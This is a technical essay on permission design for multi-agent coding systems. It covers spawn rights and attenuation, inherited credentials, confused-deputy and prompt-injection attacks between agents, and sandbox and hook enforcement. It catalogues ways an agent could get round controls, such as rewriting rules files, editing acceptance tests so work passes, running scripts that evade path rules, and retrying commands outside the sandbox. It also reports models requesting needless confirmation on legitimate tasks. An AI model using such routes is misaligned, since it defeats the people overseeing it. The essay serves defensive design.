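Waiting for trust is less convenient for people who relied on a project's shared permissions, because they have to approve commands one by one until they trust the folder or write their own rules. It also leaves a gap, since a harness may, as Joshi notes, check whether a trusted hook's configuration has changed but not whether the script that the hook runs has changed.

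### Why the rules column matters most

With write access to rules, the executor could add tests and reports to its own row, and the harness would then accept its edits to both. Without changing its row, it could also rewrite the checker's definition so that the checker approves everything, or change a hook, which the harness runs as an ordinary program. Granting permission to write rules therefore amounts to granting the other 23 cells in the matrix. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the same problem when they asked whether a user could change who may change a file's permissions. The central rule of Hegelich and colleagues' design is that a model may propose actions but "must never define its own authority".

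Letting an agent write other agents' definitions is a mistake designers are most likely to make with the supervisor, because it already starts those agents. A supervisor that can write a definition and then start the agent can obtain any right it can describe.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), lists three mandatory controls against planted instructions: limits on network access, a block on writing outside the project folder, and a block on writing configuration files anywhere. The harness must not offer the user the option of approving an agent's edit to a configuration file, so the user has to make the change by hand.

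This is stricter than the usual approval prompt, and the reasons seem sound. People who approve many prompts stop reading them. A bad configuration change also outlasts the session, and if it reaches a shared repository, it can affect everyone who copies the project. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, so a changed hook can bypass the other limits.

NVIDIA suggests applying the remaining controls in tiers:

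1. The organisation blocks access to critical files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent may read and write inside the project folder, except for configuration files.
3. Specific operations elsewhere are allowed if the work needs them.
4. Everything else is denied unless the user approves the individual case.

The second tier would let an executor edit the acceptance tests, because the guidance is meant to protect a user's machine from an agent. Protecting one agent's work from another requires the matrix's narrower write permissions.

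A file belongs in the rules class if changing it alters what an agent may do, what the harness runs, or what standing instructions agents receive. This class includes the scripts that hooks call, the record of saved approvals, and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which contain only text but influence every later session. If the project produces hooks or agent definitions, agents can edit drafts in the source folder, and a human can install the finished versions.

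The harness should load the live rules from somewhere no agent can write. YoloFS accepts rule changes only from the user. Gemini CLI ignores the policies in its standard administrator folder if other users can write there, and on Linux and macOS it also requires root to own the folder. This keeps out planted rules, but when the folder's permissions are wrong, it also discards the administrator's prohibitions. A harness that depends on the matrix should refuse to start in that case.

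### Common design errors

If a checker repairs a one-line fault itself, the merged version contains a line that only the checker has reviewed, even though the repair could be faster than explaining the fault. The checker can instead suggest the line in its report, have the executor apply it, and leave the result for a checker to review. This adds a round, which is worthwhile for a date calculation but annoying for a spelling mistake.

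Teams often give all agents a common file for progress and lessons learned. The file fits no class in the matrix, so someone adds a rule that lets every agent write to it. The executor can then leave text that looks like a verdict or an instruction from the supervisor, and other agents can't tell who wrote it. A planted instruction that the executor has read can also reach the checker through the file.

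Rules that judge each action separately are poor at catching this. Hegelich and colleagues built 12 five-step attack sequences, and an idealised policy that judged each step separately missed 4 of them. Their own system, which also tracks where the contents of workspace files came from, stopped all 12 and blocked none of 12 harmless workflows. Its perfect score is weaker evidence than the 4 misses because they designed both the system and the test cases.

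A simpler improvement is to give each role its own notes file, within the class of files it can already write, and let the other roles read it. They then know who wrote each note, although a planted instruction in the notes can still mislead them.

An agent can keep permissions from an earlier task that it no longer needs. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but when a user tells it not to ask again about a shell command, that permission applies to all later sessions in the repository. An agent that once needed a deployment command may therefore still be able to run it months later, during an unrelated repair. Setting each task's permissions from the matrix avoids this, and any exception should have an end date.

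*Aletheia* (2026) offers a practical test for permissions whose purpose nobody remembers. The test runs a task with all the requested permissions, then runs it again from the same starting files with one permission removed. The instructions, model settings and budget stay the same, and the agent can try another approach if an action is refused. If the second result still works, the task didn't need that permission. A failed second run is weaker evidence that the permission was necessary, because agents vary from run to run, so it is worth repeating the run before restoring the permission permanently.

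## Deciding which agents may start others

Only two of the nine spawn cells in the invoicing matrix are marked yes, and they allow the supervisor to start executors and checkers. A harness needs more detail to enforce this permission, because a yes alone would let the supervisor start a thousand executors, give them any instructions and leave them running after the repair.

### The parts of a spawn right

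A full spawn right settles five things:

- which roles the agent may start
- how many agents it may start, both at one time and over the whole task
- how deep the tree may grow, that is, whether a new agent may start others
- how much the new agents may spend, in money, tokens or model calls
- who writes a new agent's instructions and who sets its rights

A tree of agents can grow very large even when the limits on children per agent and on depth are small. According to *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, an agent can by default have five active children, and the tree can grow five levels deep. Those two limits alone would allow one agent 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants at once. With a depth of two, the maximum would be 30. OpenClaw also limits the total number of agents running at once, so a real tree should stay smaller.

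A limit on agents running at once doesn't limit the total, because an agent can start a new child whenever an old one finishes. A supervisor could start twenty checkers, one after another, until one accepted the change. Only a budget or a total count, such as EvoTrias's limited pool of task identities, prevents that. For the invoice repair, a reasonable spawn right might allow one level of children, one executor at a time, three executors and three checkers in total, and a fixed number of model calls shared among them.

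A system that lets agents start others also needs a way to stop those agents and withdraw their permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "orphaned instances" for agents that keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor. It adds that withdrawing a permission during a long task has to interrupt the agents already at work, because a check at the start can't catch the change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents and found that even an explicit stop can fail. A task's number can refer to a wrapper around the process, so the process may keep running after the harness reports that it has stopped.

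### How far a role can reach

An agent with few write permissions can still change many files by starting other agents. Let W(r) be the set of path classes that role r may write, and let S*(r) be the set of roles that r can start, directly or through agents it has started. Without attenuation, the reach of r is

W*(r) = W(r) ∪ ⋃ W(s), taken over every s in S*(r).

The supervisor may write only the plan, but it can start an executor, which writes source, and a checker, which writes reports. It therefore reaches 3 of the 5 path classes, either directly or through the agents it starts. The executor and the checker can't start other agents, so each reaches only the class it can write.

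Now suppose someone lets the executor start checkers, so that it can get an early opinion on its work.

| Role | May write | Reach in the original matrix | Reach with the extra cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | plan | plan, source, reports | plan, source, reports |
| Executor | source | source | source, reports |
| Checker | reports | reports | reports |

The executor's reach grows from one class to two, which looks harmless until one notices that the merge depends on exactly those two.

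W* is a worst case because it assumes that a child writes whatever its parent tells it to. A good model might refuse to accept bad code, but the parent normally writes the child's instructions, so a designer shouldn't rely on that refusal.

None of the three roles can write tests or rules, so no role can gain write access to them by starting another. Leaving those two columns of the matrix empty therefore also protects tests and rules from mistakes in the spawn columns. This protection fails if the harness has roles that the matrix leaves out. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a built-in general-purpose agent in Claude Code that has every tool. An executor that could start this agent could use it to write all five classes of file, unless a session-wide prohibition covered tests and rules.

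### Attenuation in L3M

Under attenuation, no child holds a right that its parent lacks, so W*(r) equals W(r). *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon that applies this rule and has machine-checked proofs about parts of its own code. It is written in Lean, the proof language that Trellis also uses.

A grant in L3M is a record with an entry for each kind of authority, such as shell access, the network hosts an agent may contact, or the branches it may change. The child's grant is the *meet* of the parent's grant and the role's, which means that L3M takes the narrower of the two for each entry:

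G(child) = G(parent) ∧ G(role) ≤ G(parent).

A child agent may write only the files that its parent may write and its role also allows. For example, if the parent may write the plan and source files, and the role allows source files and reports, the child may write only source files.

When a parent requests a child with more authority than the parent has, L3M refuses the request rather than trimming it. Refusal seems better because a trimmed child would start work without a right it needed, and might fail halfway or look for another way to do the task. L3M reads the parent's grant from a ledger that ordinary agents can't write to, so a parent can't overstate its rights. An agent may issue grants to its children but never to itself, and a human issues the grant at the root of the tree.

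Budgets work like loans. Each agent has a limit on its model calls and lends part of it to each child. For one batch of loans,

L₁ + … + Lₙ + A ≤ B,

where B is the parent's limit, L₁ to Lₙ are the loans, and A is what the parent still has available. A supervisor with 100 calls could lend 60 to an executor and 25 to a checker and keep 15. L3M would refuse a further loan of 20. An agent therefore can't gain budget by starting more agents.

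L3M has three levels of permission to start agents. An agent may start no others, start only children that end when the call that started them returns, or start children that outlast that call. The middle level prevents orphans. When someone retires an agent with longer-lived children, L3M retires its whole subtree, deepest agents first.

Eisenach and colleagues state carefully how much of this they proved:

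| Proved | Not covered by the proof |
|---|---|
| At spawn, a child's grant never exceeds its parent's | Anything beyond that single decision |
| A descendant's grant lies within the root's, once each ancestor's own branches and mail rights are added | Ledgers in which a human has later issued new grants |
| One batch of loans stays within the parent's limit | Later loans and returns |
| L3M creates an access token only for authority that the grant confers | Forgery of tokens, which checks during the build are meant to prevent |

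The addition in the second row is necessary because a child receives its parent's own branches, which the root's stored grant doesn't list. Without the addition, the claim would be that a descendant never has more than the root's stored grant, which is false even for a first child. Eisenach and colleagues found a concrete counterexample that an informal description of the rule could easily have missed.

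An agent can also receive a right that its direct parent lacks, because L3M checks a later grant against the rights of whoever issues it, and the issuer may be a grandparent.

The proofs assume that the Lean kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git and a few other programs work correctly. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks combine to protect the whole runtime, but they haven't proved it. An agent whose grant includes an unsandboxed shell could rewrite the ledger with a single command, and the only safeguard is a review of that command.

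### A supervisor that may not write source code

Strict attenuation makes the invoicing matrix unusable. The supervisor may write only the plan, and the executor needs to write source, so the meet is

{plan} ∩ {source} = ∅.

The supervisor can't start a useful executor or checker, for the same reason in both cases. Giving the supervisor all three rights would satisfy attenuation, but the supervisor could then write both a change and the report accepting it.

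The reach formula would have given the same result, because the supervisor reaches those three classes either way. The formula doesn't distinguish between writing a report directly and starting a checker that writes one. That distinction matters only if the supervisor can't dictate what the checker concludes, so any solution has to limit the child agent's instructions as well as its rights.

One solution is to separate the right to use something from the right to grant it. The supervisor could give an executor write access to source without having that access itself. Similarly, in Lampson's example matrix, domain 3 owned file 2 but could neither read nor write it. OpenClaw offers a limited version of this. An intake agent with restricted tools can pass work to an agent that has other tools, if the configuration explicitly grants the handoff. The grant overrides only the requesting agent's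 own list of forbidden tools. Global, sandbox and inherited restrictions still apply, as does the receiving agent's policy. OpenClaw refuses to create the child agent if it can't apply the grant safely.

A supervisor that can grant rights needs further limits. It must not be able to grant itself the right it gives the executor, and the executor must not be able to pass that right back. The supervisor also must not combine rights that the matrix keeps apart, for example by creating a child that can write both source and reports.

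Fixed templates avoid that last problem. The harness stores a definition for each role, the supervisor asks for a role by name, and the harness supplies the rights. Anthropic lets developers define such roles, including the tools each may use, in the code of the program that runs Claude. A template can also fix the instructions. To start a checker, the harness could fill in the user's original request and the exact version of the change, so the supervisor would choose only which branch to check. The executor's template has to leave more of the instructions open, because the supervisor must describe the step to carry out.

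Alternatively, a human can issue the executor's grant directly. The executor is then the supervisor's sibling, not its child, and attenuation holds without exceptions. L3M supports this arrangement, but siblings need a grant to exchange messages. However, a human has to set up every executor in advance, which is awkward when nobody knows how many the task will need.

A small program can remove that drawback. The human gives the program all three write permissions, and the program starts the supervisor, executors and checkers with one permission each. The supervisor asks the program for an executor by name. This is the same as using fixed templates with the harness as the common parent, and it suits the invoicing project because the supervisor has only two roles to start. Because the program has more permissions than any agent, it should be short, contain no model, and accept only a role,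 a branch and a description of the step from the supervisor.

### Whether anyone can tell that a right will leak

A person can compute reach by hand for three roles, but the general problem is much harder. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied systems made of an access matrix and a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, can add or remove rights and create or delete rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't have it before.

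Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. They showed how to build a matrix that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Each subject represents a square of the tape, the commands carry out the machine's steps, and the right leaks only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always detect leaks would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

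Some systems can still be analyzed despite the theorem. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also proved that the question is decidable if no command can create new subjects or objects, or if each command makes only one elementary change. Even then, the computation can take impractically long in the worst case. Harrison and Ruzzo later showed that forbidding deletions alone doesn't make the question decidable.

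Analysis of the invoicing matrix is decidable, even though agent systems constantly create new subjects, because each new agent receives one of three existing rows and no agent can change a row. The analysis therefore only has to cover the three roles, however many agents there are, and finding everything a role can start means following at most nine spawn cells. Strict attenuation simplifies the analysis further because the root's grant limits every agent below it.

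The general problem can return if agents write new role definitions that allow further changes to the rules. A designer could then no longer calculate reach in the simple way, which is another reason to keep agents out of the rules column.

### What coding agents let their children do

Claude Code follows the template approach. Each type of subagent (an agent that another agent starts) has a definition file with instructions and an optional list of tools. According to Anthropic's documentation for version 2.1.211 (July 2026), a subagent can't start other agents if its tool list omits the Agent tool. If the file has no tool list, the subagent inherits all available tools, including Agent. The executor and the checker therefore both need explicit tool lists that omit Agent.

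The entry `Agent(executor, checker)` restricts the supervisor to starting those two types of agent, but only when the supervisor runs as the main session. If the same entry appears in a subagent's definition, Claude Code ignores the names in parentheses and lets the subagent start other types too. In that case, the session's deny rules have to block each unwanted type by name.

Anthropic first let subagents start their own subagents in Claude Code version 2.1.172 (June 2026), with a limit of five levels. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that the documented defaults are now three levels and 20 subagents running at once, with no default limit on spending. It is safer to set the limits explicitly, because this is another company's account and the defaults have already changed at least once. Anthropic says in its documentation covering version 2.1.296 that Claude Code removes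 the Agent tool from a subagent at the depth limit.

Claude Code removes a few other tools from every subagent, such as the one for asking the user a question. Subagents run in the background by default, which removes some more tools, but they keep the shell and the tools for editing and writing files. A fork, which is a subagent that reuses its parent's prompt, gets exactly the same tools as its parent.

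A subagent's definition can also give it more access than its parent has. The definition can connect the subagent to outside tool servers that the main conversation can't use, and it can usually set a different permission mode, including one that skips approval prompts. Claude Code ignores both settings in definitions that come from plugins, for security reasons. But if the main session already accepts edits automatically or skips prompts, its mode overrides the subagent's, so a stricter mode in the checker's definition has no effect.

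Small details in the definition files also matter:

- If a checker has persistent memory, Claude Code automatically enables the Read, Write and Edit tools so that it can manage its memory files.
- Claude Code ignores a misspelled field without reporting an error, so a typing mistake can remove a restriction. Since version 2.1.296, the debug log has listed up to five such fields per file.
- A project's definition takes precedence over a personal one with the same name, so a downloaded project can replace the user's checker with its own. An organisation's managed definitions take precedence over both, which makes them the safest place for the matrix's roles.

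OpenCode is stricter and allows no nesting by default. A code change called *Add configurable agent spawn depth (#12251)*, which appears to belong to the source of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaces a fixed depth limit with a setting that counts the first session as level 0. The same group of settings has one for the number of agents. In tests on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that subagents inherit their parent's permissions. This inheritance satisfies attenuation but does not separate the roles, since an executor and a checker with the same parent start with the same rights unless someone narrows them.

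### Credentials that children inherit

Restricting a child agent's tools achieves little if the child also receives its parent's passwords and access tokens. A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts, and developers often store access tokens in them. A child with a shell can then use a token directly, even if the harness has removed the tool meant for that service.

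*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists two threats that follow from this. An attacker can copy an agent's token and use it elsewhere, or can hijack a subagent and do damage well beyond its task because nobody narrowed its authority. Many tokens work for anyone who has a copy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sums up this rule as "possession implies usability" and points out that such a token doesn't tie an action to the request that led to it. If the supervisor and the executor share a token, the service that receives it can't identify which one is calling.

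It is safer to start each child with an empty environment and give it only the short-lived credentials its task needs. The invoice executor and checker need no credentials. The program that merges can hold the only credential for changing the main version. *Delegation Without Trust* also requires cryptographic evidence linking each agent's authority to a human's grant. This is useful when agents from several organisations work together, but excessive for one developer's machine.

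This choice is still necessary with L3M. Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to publish.

### Requests to a more privileged agent

An agent that can't start a more powerful one may still ask one for help. *Proof-of-Continuity* defines the confused deputy problem in a way that covers both this case and Hardy's compiler. A requester that lacks a right sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy uses the right as a result. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, language models are especially prone to this because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

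The operating system does not protect against an agent handing work to another agent with greater rights, because it treats the handoff as ordinary communication between programs (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *AgentKernel*).

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. They installed a third-party search agent that had no access to the door lock. Hidden instructions made it request that the door be unlocked before each search, and the agent that controlled the lock unlocked it. Text planted in search results could make a benign search agent send the same request. Ji and colleagues also reproduced the attack in standard AutoGen and in a system whose agents send messages directly to each other. These demonstrations don't establish how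 often the attack would succeed.

Limits on a user's permission can also be lost when one agent passes a task to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user had allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. The service identifies the caller correctly but receives no information showing that the user's permission didn't cover payments.

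The calculation of reach should therefore include in S*(r) every role that acts on requests from r, as well as every role that r can start. In the invoicing matrix, the executor's final answer goes to the supervisor. If the supervisor is a model that follows instructions in that answer, the executor's reach grows from one class to three, even though the spawn cells stay the same.

Restricting the form of the message reduces this risk. Eisenach and colleagues describe a program that gives a new agent with no rights an untrusted web page and one question about it. The program accepts only yes, no or unclear as the reply. If timing and failures reveal nothing more, each reply can carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits from the page to the agent that acts on the reply. The page can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't send that agent an instruction. A supervisor written as ordinary code could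 treat the executor the same way, accepting only "finished" or "failed" and taking the executor's change from the branch.

Where agents need to exchange free text, the harness can track where a request came from. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other. It then checks the path that led to a proposed action against a set of policies. For example, one policy blocks actions of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered outside content appears earlier on the path, even several agents back. SEAgent can therefore stop an agent from unlocking a door when the request began with a search result, even if that agent has permission to unlock it.

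In Ji and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded against SEAgent. They wrote its policies for the same kinds of attack that they tested, so the result is weaker evidence that it would stop unfamiliar ones. SEAgent also allows any action that no policy matches, rather than denying it by default.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found a related gap in three widely used toolkits (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents). All three can limit which tools an agent sees, but by default none checks whether the particular values in a call are authorised. In one test, a compromised model's output contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, while Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked it because the account wasn't on a list written by the operator.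 ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and adapted.

Mellafe Zuvic tested calls from models to tools, not requests between agents. But starting an agent is a tool call, so the same gap can occur there. A harness that checks only whether the supervisor has the Agent tool will accept any role, branch or instructions. The harness should compare each of these with permitted values from a configuration that no model can write. If the parent's message could set the child's limits, a planted instruction that corrupted the message could also widen those limits.

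The choice of model for each role also affects the risk. Mellafe Zuvic reports testing 27 models with planted text that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Both groups had outliers, and the averages come without confidence intervals, so the exact ratio isn't reliable. Anthropic gives cost as one reason to use subagents, since they can run on cheaper models. A team that does this may be giving write access to source code to the agent that is easiest to hijack.

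## Enforcing write permissions

Suppose the executor can't get its invoice repair to pass the acceptance test for 31 January, so it tries to change the date that the test expects. The matrix forbids this, whether the attempt comes from a misreading of the task, a planted instruction or overreach. But the executor could make the change by calling the harness's edit tool, running a shell command that names the file, or writing a short script that opens it. It may also have access to a tool server, a separate program that offers the agent extra tools.

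A designer can try to block a write at five points: the prompt, the list of tools, a path rule or hook, an operating-system sandbox, and a separate account or machine. Li and colleagues judge such controls by three criteria from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Nothing should be able to bypass the control, nothing it restricts should be able to alter it, and someone should be able to verify that it works.

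### The prompt

The executor's instructions can include the rule "never edit the acceptance tests". The model receives it along with the user's request and everything it has read since, but no program checks the model's actions against it. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's criteria. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can argue against the rule, and the rule may disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Specialists from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training body, write in their guidance that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

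Jing tested three commercial models with the same instruction, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models judged 150 actions, including 59 bypass attempts, which are dangerous commands written in a form that simple checks tend to miss. Each model judged every action five times, and Jing used the majority answer. Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the bypass attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

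These rates understate how well the prompt would work with an attentive user. A model could answer that the action should run, needed someone's approval, or should not run. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. But the prompt had told the models to seek approval, so a model could follow it and still be counted as failing. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls. A harness that refuses unanswered requests, as Gemini CLI does when it runs unattended, would have blocked those actions.

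The more cautious models also asked for confirmation when the task was legitimate. Claude Opus 5 did so in 28.0% of these calls and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. The sentence about acceptance tests is still worth including, because it takes almost no effort to add and should make attempts rarer. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

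### The tool list

A model can't use a tool that the harness doesn't offer. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context, while a rule limited to certain paths or commands leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls. A person can also check a short tool list in a few seconds.

The list contains tool names but no paths, so an executor that needs the edit tool for the source code can also use it to edit the acceptance test. Removing the edit tool makes more sense for the checker, but it achieves little if the checker keeps the shell, which can write any file that the account can. An agent with only a reading tool and a shell can therefore still write files, though its definition may make it look read-only.

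Replacing the executor's shell with a tool that only runs the unit tests helps, but the executor can still change the acceptance test through code it wrote, which the unit tests run. The harness would detect only a permitted request to run the unit tests. Anyone who can edit the agent's definition or the harness's settings can also restore a tool that was removed.

### Path rules and hooks

A path rule can limit which files an agent may edit, which a tool list can't do. In Claude Code, an Edit deny rule for the acceptance folder applies to all the built-in tools that edit files. It also applies to file commands that Claude Code recognises in a shell line, such as `sed` and `tee`, and to files that receive a command's redirected output. It doesn't apply to some processes that a shell command starts, such as a Python or Node script that opens the file itself.

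Claude Code splits chained shell commands and checks each part, finds commands nested inside others, and asks for approval when it can't fully parse a line. But Anthropic warns that a rule against a command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A hook can apply any test to the whole tool call, and if it refuses, the call stops even when an allow rule would have permitted it. A hook can judge an edit reliably because it receives the file path, but for a shell command it receives the same text as the built-in rules and has the same difficulty judging it. The agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another tool. Li and colleagues saw Gemini CLI's agent write a file through the shell after the file tool had refused.

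Anyone who controls the settings can remove a path rule or hook, and so can an agent that can write to the settings files. A later entry in the same deny list can also make an exception by starting with an exclamation mark, which is easy to overlook in a long list. An organisation can prevent most of this with managed settings. A guide from the University of Vermont describes a managed deny rule as absolute because users can't re-allow the action.

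### Why the text of a command doesn't settle which file it opens

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* shows why adding more rules doesn't solve the problem. It describes a researcher who uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of its files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but the researcher doesn't want them to reach the language model, because everything the language model receives leaves the machine.

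The researcher listed fifteen ways the contents could reach the agent and worked out which ones the existing permission rules and sandbox would block.

| Blocked by | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The seven routes that only the sandbox blocks get past the permission rules because nothing in the command line matches a rule. The line may contain no command name covered by a rule, the protected path may not appear in it, or the program may have a different name. A command specifies a program, but the file is determined only when the program calls the operating system to open it. Before then, the program can build the path from pieces, follow a link or start another program.

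The researcher's deny list grew from 14 to 586 rules over five weeks, and from 10 command names to 145. The last revision added 30 rules but no new names. The list already blocked fifteen commands for the protected folder but had never blocked them for the other protected target, a single file, and the rule language had no way to require the same protection for both. The rules also stopped harmless work. Over seven weeks the harness refused 64 command lines, and 54 of those chained several commands, only one of which contained something forbidden.

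Neither control blocks the remaining five routes, because each uses a program that the rules already permit. The compiler is the clearest example. The agent's shell starts it, so it runs under the same account and in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. If the sandbox blocks access to the protected files, the build fails. If the sandbox makes an exception for the compiler, the agent can start the compiler in a mode that prints the files.

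Tracking which process started which doesn't solve this. In one such system that the study discusses, the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions and the build fails. An exception for the compiler would again be available to the agent, because an inherited permission can't distinguish the build from whatever started it.

Most of this is reasoning rather than measurement. The researcher ran only two of the fifteen routes, using a decoy, and the harness blocked both. No one else checked the classification. The three general claims, about command text, paths and inheritance, depend much less on the details of one product than the counts do.

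### From reading to writing

The study covers only reading, so applying it to the acceptance tests is an inference. The argument about command text should apply equally to writing, since a program can choose which file to write as freely as which file to read.

Inherited permissions should cause less trouble for writes than for reads. The compiler had to read the protected files, but no program that the executor starts normally has to change the acceptance tests. A sandbox can therefore block every process from writing to the test folder without breaking the build.

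The difficulty returns if a legitimate program needs to write there. For example, some test runners can update their stored expected results, and an executor could use an exception made for such a runner to replace the correct date with the wrong one. Git may also need to replace test files when it merges or switches branches. According to Anthropic, the command fails if the sandbox protects a file that Git has to replace, and Claude may then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox. It would be safer to let a program outside the executor's control update the branch whenever the tests change.

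Git stores committed files in its own database, so an executor with permission to commit could also record an altered test without touching the protected copy on disk. The merge program from the permission matrix guards against this by rejecting any branch that changes the tests.

### The operating-system sandbox

A sandbox enforces its limits whenever a process, or any process it starts, tries to open or change a file. It therefore blocks a script that tries to open the acceptance test, just as it blocks a command that names the test file.

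Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools, tool servers and hooks run outside it, and the sandbox doesn't run natively on Windows. When turned on, it still lets commands write almost anywhere in the project folder, including to the acceptance tests, so it doesn't by itself prevent forbidden writes to them.

The designer also has to deny writes to the acceptance folder. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that Claude Code merges the paths in Edit rules into the sandbox configuration. One Edit deny rule can therefore cover the built-in tools and, when the sandbox is on, every process a shell command starts. A deny entry in the sandbox settings alone would not stop the edit tool from changing the test.

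The table below applies the compiler study's method to the forbidden write. Its entries are inferred from the documentation and have not been tested. They assume that the sandbox is on and that no command can run outside it. The last column assumes that the whole harness runs under an account that can't write to the test files.

| Route to the acceptance test | Edit deny rule without sandbox | Edit deny rule with sandbox | Separate account |
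|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in edit tool | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Recognised shell command | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Script or unit test that opens the file | open | blocked | blocked |
| Local tool server | open | open | blocked |
| Altered test committed to the branch | open | open | open |

A more serious limitation for a multi-agent design is that Claude Code's subagents run in the same process as the session that started them and use the same sandbox configuration. This works for the acceptance tests, which no agent may change, but not for reports, which the checker may write and the executor may not. If the sandbox lets the checker's shell write reports, it lets the executor's shell write them too. To separate those rights, the designer can run the two agents as separate sessions with different settings, or block both agents' shells from writing reports and have the harness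 save the checker's final answer.

Several people and settings can also take a command out of the sandbox:

- When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the permission mode, the user or a classifier decides, or the command runs without any review. An allow rule that matches the command approves the second attempt too.
- A user can list commands that always run outside the sandbox. If one of them runs a script that the executor can edit, the executor controls what runs there.
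- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it.

Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox, and setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit if the sandbox can't start. An organisation can enforce both through managed settings. An unattended executor should have both settings and no excluded commands.

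OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can access and when it must ask for permission, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Li and colleagues found that Codex used a kernel sandbox in its default and edit-accepting modes, while Claude Code used approval prompts.

### What Jing's benchmark measured

Jing's 2026 study estimates how much protection a sandbox adds to rules that inspect requests. Its benchmark contains 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 bypass attempts, 31 attacks that alter or reuse an approval, and 32 tests with a deliberately broken component, such as a missing policy file. Five of the bypass attempts couldn't have run under any configuration, which leaves 117 for measuring attack success.

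Jing compared eight variants of the system. Five form the main sequence:

| Variant | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Attack success (95% interval) | Legitimate tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% (94.0–99.5%) | 0 |
| String gate | 51 | 43.6% (35.0–52.6%) | 0 |
| Full policy layer | 36 | 30.8% (23.1–39.6%) | 0 |
| Policy layer with a file check before running | 36 | 30.8% (23.1–39.6%) | 0 |
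| The same with a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% (4.1–14.0%) | 6 |

A sixth variant accepted only structured requests, which state an operation and its paths in fixed fields. It permitted 22.2% of the attacks that could be put in that form, but there were only 18 of these, so the rate isn't comparable with the others. The remaining two variants were a historical control and an intermediate version.

The string gate, which matches the text of commands, stopped 64 attacks that direct execution had allowed. The rest of the policy layer stopped 15 more. The file check stopped none, because it guards against a different kind of attack, in which changes are made after an approval. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36, including writes through Python and through alternative spellings of a path. No variant let through an attack that the previous one had blocked.

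The figure of 27 depends on the order in which Jing added the controls. A sandbox added first might have stopped many of the 64 attacks credited to the string gate. A paired test shows the sandbox's effect better, because it ran the same 88 attack commands with the sandbox on and off. Turning it off changed 45 of them (51.1%) from refused to executed, and none changed the other way. This also turned off the sandbox's approval step, so the file limits may not account for the whole effect.

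The final attack success rate of 7.7% is less certain than the paired test result, because for that variant Jing used a model of how the sandbox would behave and didn't run every case. When Jing ran 94 attack commands against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of those 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates agree largely by coincidence. The model had also predicted that five of the commands would have an effect, but they were five other commands.

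### Deletions and false refusals

Of the five commands that had an effect on the real sandbox, three deleted files inside the workspace, which the sandbox allowed. The result of a fourth was unclear because of scratch files the agent had created. The fifth escaped the sandbox by deleting a decoy file outside the workspace, on another volume (a separately mounted disk or partition), and reported success.

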